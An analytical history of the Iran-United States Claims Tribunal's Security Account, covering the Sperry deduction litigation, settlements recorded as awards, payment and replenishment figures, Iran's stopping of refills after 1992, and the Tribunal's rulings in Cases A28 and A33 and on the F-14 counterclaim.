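The rules allowed no appeal. The Tribunal could correct or interpret an award, but by 1984 it had turned down every request to reconsider one. It had not yet decided whether it could revise an award that a claimant had won with forged documents or perjury. This finality helped the payment procedure, because the President did not have to wait for a second ruling before notifying Algeria. Iran instead challenged awards in the Dutch courts, mainly in cases where the Iranian arbitrator had boycotted the deliberations or refused to sign. In the spring of 1984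 nobody knew whether those courts had jurisdiction.

### Sperry's $2.8 million

The Sperry Corporation had leased computer systems to Iran before the hostage crisis. Like Dames & Moore, it had sued in an American court and attached Iranian property. It lost both the attachment and the right to continue its lawsuit when the United States carried out the Algiers Accords. Sperry filed a claim with the Tribunal and then settled with Iran for $2.8 million. The Tribunal recorded the settlement as an award, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, so the money came from the Security Account.

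This award became famous for a dispute over the last step, the deduction in New York. A 1982 Treasury licence directed the New York Fed to withhold 2 per cent of each award to reimburse the government for part of its spending on the Tribunal and the account. Sperry sued to recover the money deducted from its award, arguing that the Treasury had no authority to take it. The Claims Court issued a preliminary ruling in Sperry's favour, and the executive branch then persuaded Congress to authorise the deductions by statute (Chan, 1989, *Sperry Corp. v. United States*).

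The new law, section 502 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for 1986 and 1987, also covered awards that claimants had already won. Sperry's deduction was 1.5 per cent, or $42,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1989), which left it with $2,758,000. At the original rate of 2 per cent, the deduction would have been $56,000.

Sperry argued that Congress had taken its property without just compensation. It lost in the Claims Court in 1987 but won on appeal in 1988, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in *Sperry Corporation and Sperry World Trade, Inc* that the deduction violated the Fifth Amendment. According to the Justice Department's summary for the Supreme Court, Sperry's theory was that the government had taken its lawsuit against Iran and that the award was the compensation, so any deduction left Sperry with less than it was owed. The department replied that the government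 had never taken the claim, and defended the deduction as a charge for using the Tribunal and the Security Account.

The government won *United States v. Sperry Corp* in the U.S. Supreme Court on 28 November 1989. The Court concluded that Sperry had not identified any property of its own that the government had taken without compensation. It also rejected Sperry's objections under the Due Process Clause and under the rule that revenue bills must begin in the House of Representatives.

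This result is sensible because the account spared claimants enforcement in foreign courts, which can cost much more than 1.5 per cent. The charge made no difference to Iran, since the account paid out the full award either way. The account also helped to cover both governments' share of its running costs. Iran's half of the depositary's fee came out of the interest, and the United States recovered part of its expenses from awards paid with Iranian money.

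### Settlements recorded as awards

Most American winners, like Sperry, got their money by settling. President Bush told Congress in May 1992 that 217 of the 357 awards in favour of Americans recorded settlements, while the other 140 followed a decision on the merits (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1992). In the early years settlements also accounted for most of the money. Of the $197 million that American claimants had received by 1 May 1984, Selby and Stewart attribute $163 million to 63 settlements and $34 million to 28 contested cases.

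The escrow agent acted on notice of an award, so it could not pay a settlement that was only a contract between an American company and an Iranian agency. Article 32(2) of the Tribunal's rules allowed the two sides to jointly ask the Tribunal to record their settlement as an "award on agreed terms". The President could then notify Algeria of it like any other award.

The two governments asked the Tribunal in Case A1 how closely it should examine these requests. The law report *Iran-United States (Case A/1)* (1985) summarises the Tribunal's answer, given on 14 May 1982, as a duty to consider its own jurisdiction. In practice the Tribunal checked that the claimant was an American national, that the respondent counted as "Iran" under the Claims Settlement Declaration and that the claim was of a kind it could hear. It also considered whether the settlement took account of every party to the claim.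 It asked for less proof than in a contested case, but claimants were well advised to supply some evidence of nationality every time.

The review protected the other American claimants, who all relied on the same fund. Without any check, Iran and a cooperative claimant could have agreed on an inflated sum and split it, allowing Iran to withdraw its own deposit through the claimant.

By June 1983 the Tribunal had refused to record two settlements that raised this problem. In one, the payment was significantly larger than the claim. In the other, the claimant would have received its full claim with interest, then paid more than half of that money to Iran for taxes it had earlier denied owing. The companies may not have intended to help Iran empty the account, and the second may have agreed to the taxes only to get paid, but the effect on the other claimants would have been the same.

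Selby and Stewart drew practical rules from this experience. If a settlement gave Iran credit for taxes or other counterclaims, the parties should subtract the credit first and take only the net sum from the account. A settlement paid from the account could cover goods that were part of the original claim, but Iran had to pay for new purchases with other money. The parties could still include such payments in the settlement, or give up claims that the Tribunal could not have heard, as long as the account did not pay for them.

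Claimants wanted the Tribunal to approve their settlements because they would then be paid from a Dutch bank instead of having to rely on an Iranian agency's promise. By settling, Iranian agencies could get things that no arbitrator would order. Selby and Stewart found that they settled when they wanted proper title to shares or equipment that Iran had expropriated, technical help and training, or a resumption of business with the claimant. Paying from the account was also convenient, because the money was already in the Netherlands and the agency did not need to raise foreign currency. Selby and Stewart also suspected that a few offers came from respondents who had learned improperly, from Iranian arbitrators or staff, that a damaging precedent was coming.

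The Iranian agency facing a claim usually wanted to settle, but other parts of the bureaucracy sometimes delayed or opposed the settlement. In several cases, one of the Tribunal's chambers asked for confirmation that Iran's representative in The Hague had authority to sign for Bank Markazi or the national oil company.

Some settlements were conditional. The Tribunal accepted agreements that released the money in stages, and several used an outside escrow agent so that both sides performed at the same moment. Lawyers drafting these agreements also had to plan for a condition not being met. In that case, the money should go back to the Security Account, and the Tribunal should keep jurisdiction so that the claimant could resume its case.

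### How many claims, and how much money

Published counts of the claims range from about 3,900 to over 4,700. The difference most likely comes from a large group of Iranian claims that Iran filed and then withdrew. Selby and Stewart give a total of 3,835, which breaks down as follows:

| Type of claim | Number filed |
|---|---|
| American nationals, $250,000 or more | About 520 |
| American nationals, under $250,000 | 2,782 |
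| Iranian nationals against the United States | 24 |
| Banking disputes, mostly filed by Iran | About 420 |
| Disputes between the two governments | About 90 |

Their total leaves out some 1,400 claims that the Iranian government filed against American nationals. The Tribunal held in December 1981 that it had no jurisdiction over such claims, and Iran withdrew them in 1982. Adding them to the 3,326 claims in the first three rows gives about 4,726, so the higher count probably covers every filing with a private party on one side, including the withdrawn ones. The lower count covers the cases the Tribunal had to deal with, and it could grow slightly because the governments had no deadline for bringing disputes against each other.

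By 30 September 1992 the Tribunal had issued 533 awards, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. Of these, 359 were in favour of Americans and 56 in favour of Iranians. The Tribunal had dismissed 81 claims because it lacked jurisdiction and 34 on the merits, and the remaining three awards approved withdrawals.

Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton gave Congress running totals of the payments in their regular reports on the national emergency with Iran, in force since the 1979 freeze. The first row below comes from Selby and Stewart.

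| Date | Paid to Americans | Awards in their favour | Times the balance had fallen below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 1984 | $197 million | 91 | Not reported |
| 15 October 1985 | $368 million | 146 | Not reported |
| 28 March 1989 | $1,136 million | 308 | 25 |
| 6 September 1989 | $1,282 million | 321 | 30 |
| 31 March 1990 | $1,296 million | 341 | 33 |
| 31 March 1991 | $2,024 million | 349 | 34 |
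| 31 March 1992 | $2,045 million | 357 | 34 |
| 30 September 1992 | $2,046 million | 359 | 35 |
| 31 March 1993 | $2,340 million | 367 | 36 |

The total rose by $727 million in the year to March 1991, although the Tribunal issued only eight more awards for Americans. Nearly all of the increase came from two settlements in 1990. The oil company Amoco settled for $600 million, the largest payment ever made from the account, and Iran paid $105 million to settle the small claims.

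The United States had filed all 2,782 small claims on behalf of its nationals, expecting Iran to pay a lump sum that an American commission would divide. Selby and Stewart reported in 1984 that Iran was unwilling, and the Tribunal had begun to prepare test cases instead. After the claims had waited eight years, the agreement of 13 May 1990 provided the lump sum the United States had wanted. That payment settled more than four fifths of the American claims on the docket, and the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission in Washington took over deciding who should receive how much.

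By November 1992, the Tribunal had only 85 of the larger non-bank claims left (Bush, 1992, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency*). Payments to Americans had reached $2.516 billion by March 2001, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 107-236* gave the same figure a year later. The account had therefore made about four fifths of its payments before the autumn of 1992.

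### The assault on Judge Mangård

The Tribunal made these awards in a hostile atmosphere. Iranian arbitrators sometimes refused to take part in deliberations or to sign awards. On 3 September 1984 two of them, Mahmoud Kashani and Shafie Shafeiei, physically attacked Nils Mangård, the Swedish judge who chaired one of the three chambers, at the Tribunal's building. Iran had accused Mangård of bias and tried to have him removed in 1982. The United States formally challenged both men, and the Tribunal suspended its proceedings. Iran replaced them before anyone ruled on the challenge, and the Tribunal resumed its work.

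Between May 1984 and October 1985, the number of awards for Americans rose by 55 and the total paid out rose by about $171 million. This was close to $10 million a month, a faster pace than in the Tribunal's first years. The totals are too far apart in time to show whether payments paused in the autumn of 1984, though new awards must have slowed while the hearings were suspended.

The procedure helps explain why the violence did not do more damage. An award needed only a majority, and under the Tribunal's rules a missing signature did not invalidate it as long as the award gave the reason. The President, who was never an Iranian or American appointee, then sent the notice, and Algeria gave the instruction to pay. An Iranian arbitrator could therefore stop a payment only by preventing the decision.

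Payments and refills also continued as relations between the two countries worsened outside the Tribunal. The United States banned imports from Iran in October 1987, and its navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. Between October 1985 and March 1989, the account paid Americans about $768 million, and Iran refilled it 25 times.

### Where the refills came from

Iran did not have to refill the account for at least the first four years, because by October 1985 the depositary had paid out only $368 million of the $500 million above the minimum. The good record up to then was due to the Tribunal and the custodians, since Iran only had to leave the money in place and had no way to withdraw it.

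Iran's own duty began some time after that date. In the spring of 1989 Bush reported that the balance had fallen below $500 million on 25 occasions and that Iran had replenished it each time from Account C, which held the interest. A year later he reported 33 shortfalls, all refilled from interest. To pay $1,296 million in awards and still have $500 million left, Iran needed to add at least $796 million to its original deposit, or about $24 million per refill. By September 1990 it had moved $833 million out of Account C, which is consistent with Bush's reports.

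Iran therefore met its replenishment obligation for years without sending new money to the Netherlands. The refills still cost Iran money, but only money it could not otherwise have used until the account closed. The ruling in Case A1 gave Iran this option. If Iran had won that case outright, it would have had to find about $800 million elsewhere.

The large settlements of 1990 used up this source. On 30 September 1990 the interest account held only $5.2 million and the Security Account held $272 million, well below the minimum. These figures come from a November 1990 report in the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential papers. The Security Account's balance included $200 million deposited on 21 September under a settlement between Iran and the United States. Without that deposit and a small one from an unused letter of credit, the balance would have been about $72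 million.

The same report records 36 replenishments, two of which the Accords had not required, so Iran had twice added money early. The other 34 match the number of shortfalls in the table, although the last must have been partial, since the balance was still $228 million short.

The balance for most other dates is not public, but the totals allow a rough reconstruction. By 30 September 1992 the depositary had paid out $2,046 million and still held $499.5 million. Since the account had started with $1 billion, about $1,546 million must have come in later:

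| Source of later deposits, to 30 September 1992 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest moved from Account C | $859.5 million |
| Settlement with the United States, September 1990 | $200 million |
| Unused letter of credit, September 1990 | $0.2 million |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About $486 million |

The last row must include the proceeds of oil sales. Despite the 1987 import ban, the US Treasury licensed some purchases of Iranian oil on condition that the money went into the account. Bush dated the last such deposit to 3 December 1991. The published figures do not show how many sales there were or whether Iran also deposited its own money.

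Interest supplied about 56 per cent of the refills overall, but almost none of them after 1990. Iran moved only $26.6 million out of Account C in the two years to September 1992, because the account was no longer earning enough for larger transfers. Judging by the balances and transfers, interest was about $92 million a year during the 1980s and less than $20 million a year afterwards, because much less money was on deposit.

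Refills also became slower. Paragraph 7 required Iran to make new deposits "promptly", but after the 1990 settlements it did not. The number of shortfalls stayed at 34 from the autumn of 1990 until at least March 1992, which suggests one long shortfall that Iran made up gradually. Iran must have made it up by September 1992, because by then the balance had fallen below the minimum for the thirty-fifth time. The United States brought no case over this delay. It had helped to arrange the deposits that were making up the shortfall, and would have gained little by suing Iran while the oil money was arriving.

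Later official counts of shortfalls are less reliable. Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, put the number at "almost 50", up from 36 a year earlier. But the balance stayed below the $500 million minimum for that whole year, so it could not have fallen below the minimum again. The lower figures are consistent from one report to the next and are probably right.

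### Why Iran complied

Iran's conduct has several plausible explanations, which are hard to separate because most applied at the same time. Iran may have cared about its reputation, the motive Nabavi gave for the original guarantee. It also had to consider that if the fund ran out of money, claimants could take their awards to foreign courts and pursue Iranian property there.

Iran also had its own money to recover from the two dollar accounts, and the United States did not agree to release the last large sum until November 1989. If Iran had openly defaulted on the Security Account before then, the United States would have had a reason to withhold that money. This reason to avoid default was probably strong in the late 1980s, when Iran made most of the refills, and would have weakened once the money was returned.

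The source of the refills explains more of the pattern than any of these explanations. Concern for its reputation and fear of foreign courts should have affected Iran in much the same way before and after 1990, but the cost of complying changed that year. While Account C had money in it, Iran covered every shortfall and twice refilled the Security Account when it did not have to. After the interest ran out, the refills came late, and much of the money came from transactions that needed American cooperation.

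The low cost of refills cannot fully explain why Iran kept refilling the account, because some $686 million came from sources other than interest. Iran could have resisted putting the $200 million settlement or its oil revenue into an account for American claimants, but it agreed to. The oil licences did benefit Iran in return, by reopening a market that the United States had closed.

On 30 September 1992 the account was short by only $471,063. Iran made another deposit on 8 October, according to Clinton, and then stopped refilling the account.

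## Iran stops refilling the account, 1992 to 2004

On 5 November 1992, after paying several large awards, the depositary had $253,628,936.74 left in the Security Account, about $246 million below the $500 million minimum. It telexed Bank Markazi and the other parties the same day, which obliged Iran to refill the account. Iran did not pay, and the balance was still below the minimum almost twelve years later, although the Tribunal had by then ruled against Iran twice.

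### Why Iran stopped

The refill due in November 1992 was about ten times the average of Iran's earlier ones, and the interest account could now cover only a small part of it. The depositary had paid Americans only about $22 million in the eighteen months to September 1992, then paid them $294 million in the next six months. To comply, Iran would have had to find nearly $250 million of new money at once.

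Iran later argued that the claims still pending were too small to justify a refill. That was probably not its reason in 1992. Richard Mosk, one of the Tribunal's American judges, pointed out that American claimants were then still seeking more than $1.5 billion (*Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk*, 2000). The account's balance of $254 million would have covered about a sixth of that. Claimants rarely won everything they asked for, but nobody could have been confident in 1992 that the balance would be enough. The cost of the refill better explains why Iran stopped when it did.

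On 19 January 1993, the American agent (the official who represents a government before the Tribunal) wrote to Iran's agent to demand "immediate steps". On 29 September, the United States and the New York Fed filed Case A28 against Iran and Bank Markazi.

### The deposit of 1996

Case A28 was still waiting for a hearing in February 1996, when the two governments settled a group of other disputes and the United States agreed to pay Iran $131.8 million. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records where the money went:

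| Destination | Amount |
|---|---|
| Union Bank of Switzerland, to settle Iran's case over the airliner that the US Navy shot down in July 1988 | $61.8 million |
| Bank Markazi's account at the New York Fed | $55 million |
| The Security Account | $15 million |

The $15 million consisted of the last of Dollar Account No. 2, the money from two old accounts at a Philadelphia bank, and whatever the United States had to add to reach that total. It equalled about 6 per cent of the November 1992 shortfall, so the balance stayed well below the minimum. Even the whole settlement would have covered little more than half of the shortfall.

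The United States agreed to send $55 million straight to Bank Markazi even though it was suing Iran over the shortfall. A settlement needed Iran's consent, and Iran was probably unwilling to put much more into the account. The governments also arranged for the payments, the bank receipts and the withdrawal of the cases to happen at a single meeting, so neither had to rely on the other to perform later, as the United States had to under the replenishment obligation.

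### Iran's defence in Case A28

The Tribunal heard the case on 17–19 November 1999 and decided it on 19 December 2000. By the hearing, Iran counted only two private American claims still pending, worth no more than $62 million before interest. It argued that the account held more than enough to pay them and that a refill to $500 million would serve only to punish it. Paragraph 7 set a fixed minimum, so Iran needed a legal reason to go below it.

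Iran argued first from the purpose of the account. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Paragraph 7 limited the fund to the "sole purpose" of securing and paying claims, and the depositary had paid every award promptly and in full, so Iran concluded that it had met its obligation. Iran also relied on the closing words of Paragraph 7, under which it would receive "any amount remaining" after the last award. It argued that the drafters would have named the sum of $500 million there if they had expected Iran to keep that much in the account until the end.

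The Tribunal replied that a treaty's purpose can clarify a doubtful text but cannot contradict a clear one. It also thought Iran had left out half of the purpose, because the account existed to secure payment as well as to make it, and the minimum balance was the security. The phrase "any amount remaining" had to cover a final balance above $500 million, below it or at zero, so it implied nothing about the minimum before then. In its 1986 award on Dollar Account No. 1, a case Iran had won, the Tribunal had already observed that the minimum balance implied Iran would get a substantial sum back at the end.

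Iran asked for a restrictive interpretation, as it had in Case A1. It said that no state had ever given such a guarantee in international litigation, that the United States had given none in return, and that states which post similar security can usually reduce it as they meet their obligations. The Tribunal held that the rule of restrictive interpretation, if it still existed, applied only to ambiguous terms. It added that the American promises to end the lawsuits and cancel the attachments were no less exceptional than Iran's promise to refill the account.

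Iran's point about reducing security makes commercial sense, but it hurt Iran's case. If guarantees that shrink were already familiar, the drafters could easily have chosen one, and the Tribunal noted that they had chosen a fixed minimum instead.

The Tribunal also did not find it absurd to hold $500 million against a much smaller sum in claims. Anyone could have foreseen in 1981 that the claims would eventually shrink below the minimum. Mosk compared the account to an ordinary secured loan, where the debt may fall while the value of the security stays the same. He also pointed out that for years the claims had far exceeded $1 billion, leaving American claimants without full security.

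Iran then argued that circumstances had changed, citing the fall in oil prices, the long war with Iraq and the reduced number of claims. It claimed only that these changes should affect how it performed the treaty, not that they released it. The Claims Settlement Declaration requires the Tribunal to take "changed circumstances" into account in deciding all cases. The Tribunal answered that the precedents on this clause concerned contracts, and that the stricter rule in the Vienna Convention governed treaties. It also found that all three changes were foreseeable, since the war was already under way when the governments made their agreement. The timing does not support Iran's argument either, because Iran refilled the account repeatedly in the late 1980s, when the war was still going on or had only just ended, and stopped four years after the ceasefire.

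Iran's last main argument, approximate performance, was its most unusual. Iran accused the United States of helping Iraq in the war, attacking Iranian oil platforms, maintaining trade sanctions and failing to return the Shah's assets, among other wrongs. It argued that this conduct had damaged its ability to pay and entitled it to perform Paragraph 7 in the nearest practicable way. The idea came from a 1956 opinion by Judge Hersch Lauterpacht of the International Court of Justice about South West Africa, now Namibia. He reasoned that if one party's conduct prevents a legal instrument from being applied literally, others should apply it in the way closest to its main purpose.

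The Tribunal doubted that international law contained such a principle. Lauterpacht had been writing only for himself, and in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court had declined to decide whether the principle existed. Even if it did, Lauterpacht had meant it to prevent South Africa from benefiting from its own obstruction, whereas Iran was using it to excuse its own failure to pay. Iran had also said that it would refill the account if an award required it, so performance was clearly possible. The Tribunal called Iran's refusal since November 1992 "absolute", which is a slight exaggeration given the $15 million deposited in 1996.

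In its final arguments at the hearing, Iran added that no tribunal could decide the claim, partly because the United States had not shown a quantifiable loss. The Tribunal rejected this because a party to a treaty can complain of a breach whether or not the breach has cost it money.

The Tribunal did not decide whether it had jurisdiction over the New York Fed's separate claim against Bank Markazi, which had its own duty under the Technical Agreement to make new deposits. It saw no need to, having already ruled on Iran's obligation. Mosk would have ruled against Bank Markazi as well. He noted that a central bank has a position in world financial markets to protect, which might have made Bank Markazi more sensitive than Iran's government to a finding of breach.

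### Why nobody could say how much was enough

The Tribunal did not have to decide whether the balance would cover the remaining claims, but it explained why it could not have done so. It would have had to compare the balance, which the depositary could supply at any time, with the most that the arbitrators might still award against Iran, which they could learn only by deciding all the remaining cases. Under Iran's test, the Tribunal therefore could not have determined how much security the claimants needed until it had decided their claims.

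Mosk thought this was one of the reasons for having a fixed minimum. Without one, the two governments would have to keep reassessing the outstanding claims, and each would obviously benefit if its own estimate prevailed. A fixed sum will usually be too high or too low, but both sides can tell from a bank statement whether the account meets it.

The two governments' estimates supported his view. Iran put the total at $62 million, counting only the private claims. The United States put it above $500 million because it included its counterclaim in Case B1, a case Iran had brought against it. *Obligation to Replenish Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal Security Account* (2001), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the face value of that counterclaim as well over $500 million.

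Iran argued that a counterclaim was not one of the "claims against Iran" in Paragraph 7, and that this one could never lead to a payment by Iran because at most it would reduce what the United States owed in the same case. The Tribunal looked instead at the last sentence of Paragraph 7, which keeps the account open until Iran has satisfied "all arbitral awards" against it, and a counterclaim can produce an award. This counterclaim would stop counting only if the United States withdrew it, the parties settled it, the Tribunal rejected it, or the Tribunal held that it could only offset Iran's claim. The Tribunal left those questions to Case B1.

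Assadollah Noori, one of the Iranian judges, criticized this ruling in a partial dissent. By his count only one private claim remained, and the account held more than that claim's full value with interest. The American counterclaim, he wrote, had been inactive for nineteen years. His objection had merit, because Iran could now have to maintain the whole minimum for a claim that nobody was pursuing. But if the Tribunal had ignored counterclaims, the President could have certified that Iran had paid everything, and Iran could have taken back the fund while the American government still had a counterclaim that might succeed.

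Mosk thought the account might have to cover even more. In theory, it also secured awards in disputes between the governments over the General Declaration, including disputes that neither government had yet brought. Such disputes have no filing deadline, so in his view the total could remain uncertain until the end.

### A breach without an order

The Tribunal found that Iran had been out of compliance since late 1992. It then had to decide on a remedy, and the United States had asked for two.

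The first request was for an order that Iran refill the account to $500 million and keep it there. The second was for permission to pay any money the United States owed Iran under a future award into the Security Account, instead of directly to Iran, whenever the balance was below the minimum. The United States argued that Iran owned the account, so a payment into it was a payment to Iran, and that the United States would gain nothing except an end to the breach.

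The second request reflected how little the United States had left to withhold after releasing Iran's assets. Future awards to Iran were among the few sums it still had any control over. Mosk thought it would be inequitable to excuse Iran from one of its obligations after the United States had already carried out its own.

Iran objected that the Tribunal would be enforcing awards, a task that the Claims Settlement Declaration leaves to national courts. At the hearing, Iran's agent instead promised that Iran would immediately add what was needed if the balance ever proved too small to pay an award. Iran also suggested that the Tribunal could ask the governments either to negotiate or to let the Tribunal decide the matter on grounds of fairness rather than law.

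Paragraph 7 put the money beyond Iran's reach before a claimant won, whereas the pledge would have required the claimant to trust Iran to send it afterwards. The Tribunal said it appreciated the pledge and understood why Iran thought a refill unnecessary in practice, but it held that none of Iran's suggestions was a remedy for non-compliance.

The Tribunal then refused both American requests. It saw no need for an order because it "expects both Parties to comply" and could not assume that Iran would continue to default. It rejected the second request for the same reason, without deciding whether it had the power to grant it. It said the finding of breach was in itself a partial satisfaction for the United States.

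This is the weakest part of the decision. Iran had refused to refill the account for eight years, and at the hearing it had offered to pay only if an award required it. The Tribunal had little reason to expect anything more. Its reasoning fits the second remedy even less well, because that remedy applied only if Iran stayed in default. If Iran had complied, as the Tribunal expected, the permission would never have been used and Iran would have lost nothing by it.

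Two of the three American judges defended the Tribunal's decision not to issue an order, though both would have given the United States more. In his *Concurring Opinion* (2000), George Aldrich explained that damages were unavailable because the United States had suffered no quantifiable loss. He reasoned that the Tribunal therefore had to state the duty clearly, and that an order would have added no weight because the Tribunal lacked a domestic court's power to enforce one. Aldrich was also willing to grant the second remedy, but he acknowledged that it was unprecedented and might imply a lack of confidence in Iran.

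Mosk argued that a stated expectation should count as an order. Earlier in the same case, in August 1998, the Tribunal had written that it "expects" the United States to pay Iran a certain sum promptly, and the United States had paid. This shows how the United States responded to such language, but it is not evidence about Iran. Mosk would also have allowed the United States to pay awards into the account, which he called the least drastic remedy available to it.

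The mild remedy may have helped produce a broad majority. Noori wrote that he concurred because the Tribunal had not ordered a refill, and the other two Iranian judges also joined at least part of the decision. But Bengt Broms, whom neither government had appointed, complained in his opinion that the President had proposed the final version of the operative paragraph after the last deliberations, leaving the purpose of two of its sentences unclear. President Skubiszewski took the unusual step of replying. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Statement by the President* (2000), he insisted that every member had been able to comment on the paragraph, and he accused Broms of revealing confidential discussions.

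### The American attempts to obtain an order

Iran did not refill the account after the decision. On 30 August 2001 the United States again asked the Tribunal for an order, and on 17 September the Tribunal refused. Four days later, in *Separate Opinion of Charles N. Brower*, Brower (2001) wrote that he was not surprised that a Tribunal which had declined to issue an order after "eight years and six weeks" of default would not consider one in 2001. He had returned to the Tribunal as a regular member that January, replacing Charles Duncan, and was the only member who had taken no part in the earlier decision.

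Brower still saw a reason for the request, because if the United States had said nothing, Iran might have argued that the United States had given up its right to a refill. The request had also prompted the Tribunal to restate its finding of breach, and Iran's default since December 2000 was, in his words, "undeniably knowing".

The United States next brought Case A33, which the Tribunal heard in September 2003. The United States again sought an order for Iran to refill the account, and asked for at least $100,000 for the cost of the first case, which it said Iran's inaction had wasted. At the hearing, it also asked the Tribunal to suspend all of Iran's pending claims until Iran complied.

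Iran relied mainly on *res judicata*, the rule that the same parties cannot litigate the same matter twice. In 2000 the Tribunal had refused to issue an order. Iran argued that only this refusal was binding, and that the Tribunal's statements about Iran's duty, breach and expected compliance were merely reasoning.

In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (9 September 2004), the majority held that the whole operative paragraph was binding, including the finding of breach. It also treated the claim as new, because a continuing breach lasts as long as a state fails to perform and the earlier decision had dealt only with the period up to December 2000. The majority cited two cases between Colombia and Peru over a politician who had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. In the first, the International Court held that the grant of asylum was irregular, and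 in the second, that Colombia had to end it.

Noori objected strongly in the *Separate Opinion of Assadollah Noori*. He found it ironic that the majority called the operative paragraph final and then used the word "expects" to undo that paragraph's last sentence. He noted that nobody in the first Lima case had asked the Court to order the politician's surrender, whereas the United States had asked for a refill in 2000 and lost. The Tribunal had also dismissed the same request in 2001, after eight months of continued default, without treating it as a new claim.

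The Tribunal's 2001 refusal is hard to reconcile with the majority's theory. But Noori's reading would have let Iran make that refusal permanent by not paying, even though the Tribunal had withheld the order only because it expected Iran to pay.

On the merits, the majority acknowledged that its expectation "did not materialize" and that its reason for refusing an order no longer applied. It "requested" Iran to comply with its obligation, explaining that its orders usually took the form of requests, so the wording was not meant to weaken the ruling. It also said that it had no power to enforce its decisions and had now done all it could.

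The majority refused to suspend Iran's claims because the Declarations required the Tribunal to decide them. It also rejected the request for costs, as it always did in disputes between the two governments over the Declarations. Suspension was the only measure before the Tribunal that would have put real pressure on Iran, since Iran still wanted rulings on its own claims. But no clause made Iran's right to a hearing depend on the balance of the Security Account. The drafters could have included one, just as they could have included the declining minimum Iran had wanted in Case A28.

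The delays prolonged Iran's default. Case A28 was heard more than six years after it was filed, and that wait made up most of the time before the first ruling.

| Date | Event | Time since 5 November 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 1993 | The United States files Case A28 | Nearly 11 months |
| 17–19 November 1999 | Hearing in Case A28 | 7 years |
| 19 December 2000 | The Tribunal finds a breach and refuses an order | 8 years and 6 weeks |
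| 17 September 2001 | The Tribunal refuses the renewed request | 8 years and 10 months |
| 29–30 September 2003 | Hearing in Case A33 | Nearly 10 years and 11 months |
| 9 September 2004 | The Tribunal requests compliance | 11 years and 10 months |

### Whether the guarantee failed

By the standard of Paragraph 7, the guarantee had failed. The depositary gave notice on the day of the shortfall, but by September 2004 Iran had ignored the $500 million minimum for almost twelve years, longer than the period from the account's opening to November 1992. The legal process took eight years to confirm what the Tribunal considered obvious from the text, and nearly four more to produce a request that the Tribunal could not enforce.

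At the hearing in September 2003, Iran's agent said that no private American claims were left unpaid. He renewed Iran's pledge to add money to the account if an award required it, this time until the Tribunal had disposed of the American counterclaim. Iran admitted that it had not followed the letter of the agreement but insisted that it had fulfilled the agreement's purpose.

The payment figures support Iran on this point. Total payments to Americans rose by about $470 million between 30 September 1992 and March 2001. At least $246 million of this had been paid by 5 November 1992, because the account balance had fallen by that much. Later payments therefore came to at most about $224 million, which the $254 million left in the account could cover even without the 1996 deposit.

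Both readings are correct, because they concern different parts of the arrangement. Iran broke its promise to add money once keeping it became expensive, but the money already in the account could still pay awards because Iran could not withdraw it. The deposit may also have helped to keep Iran engaged with the Tribunal. The United States argued that the account secured Iran's continued cooperation as well as payment. Iran could recover the balance only when the last claim had ended, which gave it a reason to cooperate, though a weaker one when the account held only half the required minimum.

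The deposit covered the later payments by a fairly narrow margin. Those payments came to roughly 15 per cent of the $1.5 billion that American claimants were still seeking when Iran stopped refilling the account. If the Tribunal had awarded a fifth of that sum, about $300 million, the account would have run out of money, even with the extra $15 million. The last winners would then have had to rely on Iran's pledge or try to seize Iranian property through foreign courts.

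## The account after the last private claim, 2004 to 2026

By September 2003, according to Iran's agent, no private American claim was left unpaid. The Security Account stayed open because the President of the Tribunal may certify its end only when Iran has satisfied all awards against it, and the US government still had a counterclaim about military secrets in Case B1 that might produce one more. The account had been created mainly for American companies and citizens, but it now secured the US government's counterclaim.

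### The F-14 counterclaim

Between 1974 and 1978 Iran contracted with the US government for 80 F-14 fighters and 694 Phoenix missiles. The contracts required Iran to protect classified parts and information as closely as the United States did. The United States alleges that Iran failed to do so, and that the United States had to modify its own equipment at substantial cost as a result. It filed the counterclaim on 31 March 1982, in response to Iran's claims over military purchases, and asked for its costs so far and any future ones, so the sum at stake could grow.

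Iran raised four objections to the counterclaim. It argued that the Tribunal could not hear counterclaims between the two governments, that this one had not existed on 19 January 1981, the date of the Algiers Accords, that it arose from a separate secrecy agreement of 1974, and that it was too vague. The parties discussed the counterclaim at a conference in 1983 and exchanged further briefs until 1991. The Tribunal had still not ruled on any of the objections in December 2000, when it held in Case A28 that the counterclaim was enough to keep the $500 million minimum in force.

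Five months after that decision, the Tribunal asked both governments whether they wanted an early ruling on its jurisdiction and on whether the counterclaim could be more than a set-off. A set-off cannot produce an award against Iran, so a ruling that the counterclaim was only a set-off would have removed the last known reason to keep the account open.

The United States was strongly reluctant to have these questions decided first, and Iran had no objection. Each position suited that government's interests, since an undecided counterclaim kept Iran's money in the account. The United States may also have had ordinary reasons for not wanting to argue its case in pieces.

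The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled on 9 September 2004, the same day as its decision in Case A33, that it could hear counterclaims in contract cases between the governments. The Claims Settlement Declaration mentions counterclaims only in connection with private claims, but the Tribunal found the text inconclusive and relied on how the governments had behaved. Iranian ministries and state companies had filed counterclaims of this kind in several other cases. Iran's first reply to the American counterclaim, in July 1982, did not deny that the Tribunal could hear such claims. Iran raised that objection only nine months later.

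But the ruling covered only counterclaims that already existed on 19 January 1981 and arose from the same contracts as the main claim. The Tribunal postponed deciding whether the American counterclaim met these conditions until it heard the merits. It also postponed the question of set-off, which it had left to Case B1 when it decided Case A28. The Tribunal asked Iran to restore a $500 million balance on the same day that it left open whether it could hear the only pending claim the money was known to secure.

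### Certification, refills and the balance

As far as is known, no President of the Tribunal has given the closing certification, and none could properly have done so while the counterclaim remained undecided.

No refill after September 2004 is known either, and Iran had little reason to make one. It had maintained since 1999 that it would add money only if an award required it. After the last private claim, a refill would have tied up several hundred million dollars for the benefit of the US government alone.

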